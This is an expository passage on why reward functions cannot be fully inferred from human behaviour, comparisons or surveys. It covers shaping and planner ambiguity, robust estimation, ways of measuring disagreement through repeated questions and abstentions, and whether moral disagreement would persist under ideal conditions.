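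When rewards depend only on the state and the action, two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this result in 2002 for models of repeated choice.

Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the outcome of an action, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients and leaves the other half with a lasting side effect. One reward function gives 10 for a cure and 0 for the side effect, and another gives 0 for a cure and 10 for the side effect. The drug has an expected reward of 5 under both, so an observer cannot tell from a doctor's decisions to prescribe it which reward function the doctor has.

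### States that nobody visits

Behaviour also reveals nothing about the rewards of states and actions that the demonstrator never visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves an exact result for a noisily rational demonstrator with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics. Two reward functions lead to the same observed behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term plus arbitrary changes to states and actions that the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting. Earlier proofs covered finite sets of states and actions, and this one also covers continuous sets, such as the positions of a robot arm.

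They also show that, for reward functions built from weighted features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error leaves out the combinations of features that behaviour cannot reveal, and errors in those combinations can stay as large as they were at the start.

A noisily rational person tries every available action sooner or later, so the only states they never visit are those they cannot reach. A perfect decision-maker also avoids some states they could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in these avoided states can vary widely without changing the person's behaviour, as long as they are not high enough to make visiting them worthwhile.

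Their results for the main kinds of data are as follows.

| Unlimited data | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state, from a perfect decision-maker | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Shaping, shifts of reward between outcomes that keep the average, and unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses from the start | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and unreachable moves |
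| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Impossible moves only |
| Perfectly consistent comparisons of stretches of any length | Impossible moves, scale and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and their zero point |
| Choices between gambles over complete courses | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, scale and unreachable moves |

Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length look almost ideal, but the result assumes that people compare every possible stretch. The hospital assistant has no comparisons that reach three centuries ahead, so it cannot rule out H3.

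### When the ambiguity does harm

Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced them. The notable exception is perfectly consistent comparisons, as in the gamble with a prize of 9 or 11.

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can disagree when a system uses them in an environment with different dynamics. Suppose a new version of the drug cures 90 per cent of patients instead of half. Its expected reward is now 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. If another treatment has a reward of 6 under both, only the first function favours the new drug, although the two functions agreed about the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever expected rewards are chosen for the actions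 whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour exactly and produces those expected rewards in the new environment. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on outcomes, and it covers every kind of data that a learner could compute from the long-run values of actions, including all demonstrations.

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping on its own preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided the shaping formula holds for every possible move, including moves the learner has never seen. In a hypothetical second hospital, attempts to stabilise a patient fail half the time, and a failed attempt ends the treatment with a reward of 0. The original reward function gives stabilising an expected return of 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 = 3.6, so operating at once, at 6, is now better. A learner with the shaped function might assign a return of 5.2 to the attempt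 whether or not it succeeds, and would then wrongly prefer stabilising to operating at once, which it values at 4. The shaping formula would correct this by assigning −2 to a failed attempt, but no attempt failed in the first hospital, so its data contain no evidence for the −2.

Economists often remove the shaping ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls an anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor action is replacement, because the model specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. All other rewards then follow from behaviour. This works if the fixed numbers are right, but we cannot tell from behaviour whether they are. A designer who fixed the surgeon's rewards at 4 for operating at once and 0 for operating on a stable patient would recover the shaped column of the table and see no conflict with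 the data.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries instead to learn which part of a reward is shaping. According to Kang, this removes the ambiguity only if rewards depend on the state alone, each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

### Limiting the damage

A designer who cannot remove the ambiguity can still measure it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that dividing ambiguity into harmless and harmful is all or nothing, since two reward functions may lead to different policies with nearly the same value. Their method takes the identified set and a loss that depends on the intended use, then picks the answer whose worst loss over that set is smallest. They call this worst loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback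 for that use.

One such use is estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Let M and m be the largest and smallest differences in expected return under any reward function that fits the feedback. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates M and m from finite data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error exceeds the uninformativeness, (M − m)/2, by no more than a margin the user chooses. The data and computation it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies all the feedback constraints with some slack.

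In a small demonstration of Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice prefers one policy to another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values for this difference still ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.2, which limited the worst possible error to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have produced an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

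The same calculation applies to the drug that becomes less effective with use. Suppose that restricting it means 100 fewer life-years today and 150 more in three centuries. If w is again the weight of a future life-year, the net benefit of restriction is 150w − 100. This is between −100 and 50 when w is between 0 and 1, so the robust estimate is −25, with an error of up to 75. The bound holds only if the true reward function is in the set, which depends on having the right choice model.

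### When the choice model is unknown too

Knox and colleagues show that what comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on the assumed model of how people choose. Most reward learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. If two stretches on the grid each lose 2 points, but one heads for the goal and the other wanders away from it, this standard model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a stretch by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Their model predicts that most people choose the stretch heading for the goal. They prove that unlimited comparisons judged by regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even where a constant would mislead the standard model. The regret model also predicted their participants' choices in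 a delivery game better than the standard model did. A learner unsure which model is right could therefore infer two different reward functions from the same answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the learner knows the person's complete policy, which is the best behavioural data it could have. Speaking is an action, so the policy includes everything the person would say about their own values.

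Two unknowns together explain a person's policy. The reward function R represents what the person values, and the planner p, which reflects their skill, haste and bias, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible if p(R) is the policy the learner observed. The learner can use behaviour to rule out pairs, but it cannot rule out any R on its own, because for every R some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores its input and always produces that policy.

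Armstrong and Mindermann call several of the compatible pairs degenerate. These pairs fit the data perfectly, but their inferred rewards would be useless or dangerous for a machine to try to maximise.

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
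| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person would do |

### A rational person and an anti-rational one

Behaviour cannot reveal whether an agent is rationally pursuing a reward function or anti-rationally pursuing its negative. Suppose a doctor always treats the patient who would gain more life-years, and must choose between patient A, who would gain 20, and patient B, who would gain 5. The doctor may value life-years and be fully rational, in which case the rewards are 20 and 5 and the doctor picks the higher one. Or the doctor may want to minimise life-years and be fully anti-rational, in which case the rewards are −20 and −5 and the doctor picks the lower one, which again means treating A. The doctor would make the same choice under both readings in every possible case. The doctor would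 also give the same answers in every interview, since an anti-rational doctor who wanted to be understood would say the opposite of the truth.

The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry. It depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a person with reward R and β = 1 gives each answer with the same probability as a person with reward −R and β = −1. No answer can therefore shift the odds between these two possibilities.

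An assistant that accepts the first reading should treat A, while one that accepts the second should treat B, because it should pursue the doctor's supposed values without copying the doctor's supposed irrationality. Compromising is not safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret (the return lost compared with the best policy) at least half of the largest possible. For example, tossing a coin between A and B loses 7.5 life-years on average if the doctor values life-years (R), and it also falls 7.5 short of the best choice if the doctor has the opposite values (−R). Changing the odds to favour one patient reduces one loss and increases the other by the same amount.

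### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations gives a learner little reason to reject the degenerate pairs, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given any compatible pair, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and another can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds almost no complexity, and a program that searches for the lowest number is about as short as one that searches for the highest.

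The sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to quantify that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greater length is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of this sort and with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. If they are right, and the prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, a sensible pair that is 100 bits longer starts at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against, and no observation can improve those odds.

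The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which converting between pairs takes little code. They extend the argument to some measures that also count running time. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, republished Armstrong's informal version of the argument with a note by Rohin Shah. He wrote that the proof does not clearly apply to every method of penalising complexity in machine learning, though he found it suggestive.

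Armstrong gives an example in which the competing readings are all plausible, unlike the reading of doctors as anti-rational. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses another. Perhaps it always wanted to press the first button, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch freed it from a social obligation. Or the switch may have changed what it enjoys. All three accounts are consistent with the agent's complete program as well as its behaviour.

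### How much the replies remove

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing the problem by adding normative assumptions, which are claims about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation alone. They note that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

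Small assumptions remove much of the ambiguity. Requiring β to be positive excludes the anti-rational doctor. Requiring people to do better than chance by their own standards also excludes the planner that ignores rewards. The pair that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does satisfies both requirements, since it makes the person perfectly rational. Excluding it requires an assumption about the reward function, for example that rewards depend on features of the patients and not on which patient the person would pick. Keswani and colleagues make such an assumption in their kidney study when they estimate one weight per feature. A designer who assumes the whole Bradley-Terry model removes all doubt about the planner and is left with the ambiguities of constants, scale, shaping and unvisited states, but the learner will then mistake a systematic bias for a value.

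Inferring a person's values from what happens inside their head would also require an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet either to win money or to let an attractive opponent win. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards, she seems to want the money. If it estimates them from her opponent's confident manner and calls when her chances look poor, she seems to want to lose. That inference works only if the parts of the procedure represent what they appear to represent, and someone would first have to establish that for a human brain.

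Another reply is to model human error directly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) survey models of people who overweight the immediate future or dislike risk. They cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. They also cite an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be completely right.

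Error models can be tested to some extent, because different planners lead to different predictions once a designer restricts the possible reward functions. This is how Knox and colleagues could compare regret with summed rewards. But better prediction cannot establish that a regularity in behaviour is an error. For example, measuring how steeply people discount the future doesn't show whether they should. If people voted to prescribe the weakening drug freely, the vote would reflect a value they hold under H3, but a mistake under H1 combined with short-sightedness.

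Combining several kinds of data helps most when the planner is known. Skalse and colleagues prove that using two data sources together leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each resolves something the other does not. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so observing people in several environments is more promising. For example, a doctor who prefers the improved drug to the treatment worth 6 must value the cure and not the side effect.

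Extra sources of behaviour reveal less about a reward function when the planner is unknown. Suppose an assistant has both a doctor's decisions and the doctor's answers to questions, and each could come from a rational or an anti-rational process, giving four combinations. If the decisions and answers agree, two combinations remain: the doctor is rational in both or anti-rational in both. More sources can add to this agreement, but they never determine the sign of the reward function. Assuming that the doctor answers honestly and competently would settle the sign, and would let the assistant use the answers to find mistakes in the decisions.

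## What can a learner infer from people's disagreement?

The calculations so far assume that all answers come from one reward function. Suppose instead that half the public holds H1 and the other half H2, and that the hospital assistant asks 100 people its question about patients A and B. If its model allows for only one reward function, each answer still shifts the odds between H1 and H2 by a factor of four. A 55 to 45 split in favour of H1 could easily arise by chance, but it would make the assistant nearly certain of H1, because it moves the odds by a factor of 4¹⁰, to about a million to one.

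A model that allows for disagreement avoids this mistake, but it still has to explain the split. Everyone may be unsure, so that each person would choose A about half the time. People may be divided into two equal camps with firm views. Or the two patients' claims may be incomparable, and people pick at random because they have to answer the form.

| | Everyone is unsure | Two firm camps | Incomparable options |
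|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forced answers for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One person gives different answers when asked twice | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| People decline to choose, if they may | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An anonymous forced-choice survey can supply only the first two rows, which are the same in every column. Yet the assistant should respond differently in each of the three worlds. If everyone is unsure, it can average the answers and treat the patients as about equal. If there are two camps, the average matches nobody's view, and the assistant might do better to advise each doctor by that doctor's own priorities. If the options are incomparable, the assistant should ask something else or leave the choice open.

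### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much a forced-choice survey leaves open. In their model each person has a stable type, which covers their values but also their habits and their reading of the question. Asked about a given pair, a person's true response is +1 (prefers A), −1 (prefers B) or 0 (no strict preference). Let m be the average response of a given type, and a the probability that this type responds with 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

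- the average preference μ, which is the mean of m over all people;
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between people;
- the non-binary mass α, which is the mean of a.

If the form has no box for 0, the model assumes that people in that state toss a fair coin. The share of answers for A is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so unlimited answers determine μ and leave the other two anywhere in the region

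α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

where both are at least zero. The theorem is exact: every pair of values in the region belongs to some population that produces the same split, and no pair outside it does.

Someone who has no preference on a fraction a of occasions can lean either way only on the remaining 1 − a, so |m| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging this over people gives the first inequality. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m|, so the mean of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from the mean of m² gives the variance, and subtracting it from the bound gives the second inequality.

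The whole region is attainable. For example, suppose the split is 70 to 30, so μ = 0.4, and α is 0.2. If everyone is alike, and each person prefers A 60 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and neither 20 per cent, then τ is 0. If instead 60 per cent of people always prefer A, 20 per cent always prefer B and 20 per cent never prefer either, τ reaches its maximum of 0.64. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value of τ in between, and the survey result is 70 per cent for A in each case.

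The region of possible values for α and τ shrinks as agreement grows. At an even split, α and τ can take any values that add up to 1 or less. At 95 to 5, α cannot exceed 0.1 and τ cannot exceed 0.19. A forced-choice survey therefore reveals least about the sources of disagreement on the most contested questions. Saravanan and colleagues add that if two worlds share the same μ, any test based on such a survey will pick the wrong world at least half the time in one of them, so no such test can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

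### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Two answers from different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and two answers from the same person with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2.

Suppose half the people choose A nine times out of ten and the other half choose B nine times out of ten. Two people picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The difference is 0.32, and τ is twice that, or 0.64. This matches the definition, because m is +0.8 for one half and −0.8 for the other, and the variance of m is 0.64.

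Boerstler and colleagues collected the kind of data this rule needs. Their participants repeatedly chose between two kidney patients, making 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of patients and features to make the repetition harder to notice. They analysed 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second, which showed each of the six pairs twice per session.

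Only 5 of the 52 participants never reversed their choice on a repeated pair. Accidental selections explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Answers that went against a participant's usual choice also took longer. On the most evenly split pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched the usual choice.

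That pair divided the answers 52.9 to 47.1, so two answers from different people would disagree 2 × 0.529 × 0.471 = 49.8 per cent of the time. Participants chose their own favourite 86.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. A person who does so with frequency s gives two different answers with probability 2s(1 − s), which averages about 19 per cent over the participants. The difference between the two rates is about 0.30, so τ is about 0.6, where the maximum for such an even split is almost 1. Asking each participant once would have shown a near tie, but the repeats suggest that most participants had a firm preference and a minority wavered.

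The rule assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their type. If someone remembers an earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent, their views will look firmer than they are. A long gap between questions reduces that problem but gives people time to change. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to the same participant in different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The measured value of τ therefore depends partly on how long the researchers wait between questions.

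### Letting people decline to choose

Asking people the same question again cannot separate the first and third columns of the table, because a random answer looks the same whether the person's preference wavers or they have none. On the evenly split kidney pair, 13.6 per cent of answers went against the person's usual choice. An answer picked at random would do so half the time, so people could have been picking at random for anything between 0 and 27 per cent of their answers.

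The share of people who abstain when allowed to is α. Abstentions alone don't separate the first two columns, since people who waver and people in firm camps both answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining all three quantities requires both repeats and abstentions. Anonymous forced choices determine only μ, adding only repeats determines μ and τ, and adding only abstentions determines μ and α.

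However, people who would rather not choose do not always split evenly when they have to. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 15 kidney dilemmas to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also ask for a coin flip. The second group asked for the coin flip in 275 of 930 answers, chose the more popular patient in 581 and the less popular one in 74. If everyone who wanted the coin flip had split evenly when forced to pick, the less popular patient would have received about 23 per cent of the first group's answers, but the actual figure was 17 per cent. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted the coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time if forced to choose.

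This weakens even the one conclusion that forced choices were supposed to support. The average preference for the more popular patient was 0.67 in the group that had to choose and 0.55 in the group that could decline. Saravanan and colleagues assumed a fair coin because that assumption is the most favourable to forced choices. If the coin has an unknown bias, the survey does not determine μ either.

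People may also abstain for different reasons. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons for indecision: the options may be too similar, both may be too bad or too good to choose between, or each may be better in some respect. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict from indifference within one person. Choosing whether a runaway trolley hits your mother or 1,000 strangers brings two strong priorities into conflict, while choosing whether it hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag involves no priority. A person may abstain in both cases, but slightly improving one option could tell the cases apart, as it does with ties and incomparability.

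In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if the reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference. Knowing that a person's priorities are balanced or opposed helps the learner locate the boundary between choosing one option and choosing the other, and a forced pick hides that information.

Some priorities concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, people may want a hospital's policy not to burden one group disproportionately, and what this implies for patients A and B depends on how the policy treats everyone else. Flanigan and Si also show that when this dependence is strongest, comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the priority at all, even to a learner that allows for it. Abstentions do not address this limit directly, and repeating the same case would not help because the missing information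 concerns other cases.

### A test on synthetic data

Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a learner could use these channels to choose the right response to disagreement. They generated all the data from their own model. Three groups of questions had the same average preferences, and so the same forced-choice results, but differed in the other two quantities.

| Correct response | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
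| Average out the noise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask further or abstain | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The learner asked further if its estimate of α exceeded 0.15, personalised if only its estimate of τ did, and otherwise averaged. With 512 anonymous answers per question and nothing else, it did little better than chance. Repeats alone let it recognise the camps, while abstentions alone let it recognise the questions that called for asking further. With both, it reliably chose correctly among the three responses, using for each question at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 answers with the option to abstain.

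The test confirms that the estimates work with modest samples when the model is true. It provides no evidence that people have fixed types, give independent answers when asked again or toss fair coins. It also does not show whether the extra answers are worth collecting, which depends on the decision at stake. The general guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires sixteen times as many repeat pairs as answers with the option to abstain.

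### Hidden types of people

Knowing τ does not tell a learner what the camps want. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that a learner cannot recover the different reward functions in a population when each person answers once, comparing two options. Suppose half the people favour patients who would gain more life-years and the other half favour, equally strongly, those who would gain fewer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two camps' probabilities of choosing a given patient add up to 1 for every pair, so the combined answers always split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about life-years.

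Asking each person to choose the best of three can separate these populations. If the three patients' rewards are 2, 0 and −2 for the first group and the reverse for the second, each group picks its favourite 87 per cent of the time and the middle patient 12 per cent. The middle patient then gets 12 per cent of all answers, compared with 33 per cent if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice from each of an unlimited number of people is enough to determine the whole distribution of reward functions. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, and that people's preferences do not affect which options they see. Many different pairwise comparisons per person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

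The experiment used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. For the opposites, models trained on choices among three options predicted preferences with 58 per cent accuracy, against 52 and 55 per cent for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, models trained on pairs were slightly more accurate, at 65 per cent against 63. Models given everyone's type reached 71 to 77 per cent. Adding a third option made the types identifiable in theory, but the gain in accuracy was small in this test.

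Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result about correlations, which measure how well a person's liking for one option predicts their liking for another. They assume that the values people attach to options follow a normal distribution. Infinitely many patterns of correlation then fit the same pairwise comparisons, but choices of the best of three options identify the pattern, up to a shift and change of scale that don't affect choices.

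*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous answers do not determine the average reward across people. Suppose three-quarters of people value A above B by 1, and the remaining quarter value B above A by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 55 per cent of answers favour A, although B has the higher average reward, by 0.5. If everyone valued A above B by 0.2, 55 per cent of answers would also favour A. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two populations, because people would contradict themselves about 30 per cent of the time in the first and almost 50 per cent in the second.

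### Reward models that learn a variance

Some reward models predict a spread as well as an average score for each reply, in order to represent disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone do not determine that spread. If two replies have average rewards r₁ and r₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the model gives the first reply a probability of winning equal to

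F[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)],

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves the probability unchanged, so a learned spread of 2 has no meaning by itself. In the case of an even split, r₁ equals r₂ and the probability is 0.5 whatever the spreads are.

Their remedy is to add judgments of single replies against two fixed quality thresholds, t₁ and t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the probabilities of passing the lower and the higher threshold. Then

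s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and one reply passes the lower threshold 84 per cent of the time and the higher one 50 per cent. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average r and the spread s are both 1. If another reply passes the lower threshold 69 per cent of the time and the higher one 50 per cent, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better reply, small models trained on one of the datasets scored 72 to 76 per cent without the thresholds and 78 to 82 per cent with them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the versions with thresholds scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below the 59.3 per cent of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The threshold labels came from existing reward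 models and AI judges, not from people. The competing models did not receive these labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

Even a correct estimate of the spread does not show where it comes from, because a reply can have the same r and s whether it divides people into camps or each person wavers about it. Telling these cases apart still requires repeated answers from the same people.

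### Why annotators disagree about chatbot replies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same replies. Excluding cases where people had at most slight preferences, annotators diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each.

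| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is consistent with persistent disagreement, but the evidence is indirect. They judged the causes themselves by reading 50 cases per dataset, and agreed only moderately. They also did not test whether the same annotator would give the same answer again.

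Standard reward models largely failed to reflect these divisions. One model trained on HelpSteer2's majority labels predicted an average reward gap of 1.57 between two replies when annotators agreed on which was better, and still predicted a gap of 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A language model trained on such rewards learns to favor one side's preferences even when annotators are divided.

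Some of the persistent disagreement in these datasets is about what the user meant rather than about values. For example, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described such a server, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who read the request differently could keep disagreeing however often they were asked, and τ would include all of that disagreement. Asking the user what they meant might resolve it immediately.

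### What a new channel removes

If the assistant gives equal probability to the three worlds in the first table, it has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which one it is in, and no number of anonymous forced answers will reduce that. Asking the same people again shows whether there are camps, which lowers the expected uncertainty to 0.67 bits, and allowing abstentions removes the rest. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible only when the assistant is limited to anonymous forced answers.

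The assistant's uncertainty about how a stranger will answer if forced to choose is one bit in all three worlds, and the new channels don't reduce it. They only let the assistant identify which kind of uncertainty it is, but this has practical consequences. In a world of firm camps, one answer from the stranger is enough to predict the next, whereas earlier answers to the same question don't help if the stranger is unsure or finds the options incomparable.

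Even with a correct label, the assistant could learn exactly how many people put life-years first and still not know whether it should do the same, or whether the camps would ever agree. The odds between H1 and H3 remain at two to one, because the repeats and abstentions still concern present-day patients. If reward differences determine how often people repeat an answer or abstain, both hypotheses predict the same data.

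## Would moral disagreement survive unlimited evidence?

Most people in Boerstler and colleagues' study chose the same kidney patient when asked again. That stability does not show whether the camps would still disagree if everyone knew the relevant facts and had time to think. A supporter of life-years might change sides after learning how unreliable survival forecasts are, or might hold firm whatever the evidence. The hospital assistant needs only a modest number of answers to learn which rule a particular doctor follows, but it may be much harder to determine whether the hospital should follow H1 (life-years) or H2 (the worst off).

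Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts and were willing to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the corresponding term "radical" for disagreement that would remain in the best circumstances human inquirers could hope to reach. *An Alternative to Relativism* uses "convergentism" for the opposing view that moral beliefs are true or false, that their truth is the same for everyone, and that we would all agree on it under ideal conditions.

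### Facts, bias and haste

Many moral disputes rest on disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty only because one believes it deters murder and the other doesn't. In that case, good enough data would end the argument. Other disputes are only apparent. One society may accept polygamy and another reject it because their circumstances differ, while both apply the same basic principles. Self-interest leads people to resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do, and prejudice and lack of imagination also distort judgment. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning has a short history, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

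Slavery, once intensely debated and now far less controversial, is the best example for the view that moral disagreement would fade with enough evidence. But agreement can have causes other than moral discovery. J. L. Mackie argued that moral codes reflect ways of life: people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of this kind might explain agreement as well as disagreement. If approval of slavery faded because economies stopped depending on it, the new consensus would be weak evidence about what is right, though it would still help an assistant whose only task was to predict what people will come to accept.

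### What might be left over

*An Alternative to Relativism* gives two examples of disputes that might survive any amount of information and philosophical work. One is whether the death penalty is immoral even when it deters. The other is whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly. Each example already specifies the fact that people usually argue about.

The most discussed empirical example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders, who protected their cattle by keeping a reputation for retaliation. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this difference would probably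 survive ideal conditions, since neither side seems to be missing a fact. Richard Brandt had earlier found differences in basic moral attitudes between Hopi and white Americans that he could not trace to different factual beliefs.

The usual reply is that few people in either group have examined their moral beliefs systematically. The standard method is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Doris and colleagues accept that their conclusion is tentative. But moral philosophers do use this method, and utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an action right. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* argues that reflective equilibrium probably does not produce convergence.

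Neither side has an agreed list of the shortcomings that ideal conditions would remove. Some philosophers think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it can help people see what matters. In the hospital case, a supporter of life-years might dismiss sympathy for the sickest patient as a bias, and a supporter of the worst off might call it moral perception. Each could then describe "ideal conditions" in which their own view wins. Partly for this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical as premature.

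### The merging theorem

Probability theory offers a cleaner version of the question, in which the people are perfect Bayesians and the evidence never runs out. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two agents, P and Q, who receive the same growing stream of evidence. In the long run, this evidence settles every question they have probabilities about. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be their beliefs after n pieces of evidence, and let d(Pₙ, Qₙ) be the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. If every event with probability zero for Q also has probability zero for P, then

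P gives probability 1 to the outcome that d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The condition, called absolute continuity, means roughly that anything possible under P is also possible under Q. If the reverse also holds, both agents expect to end up agreeing.

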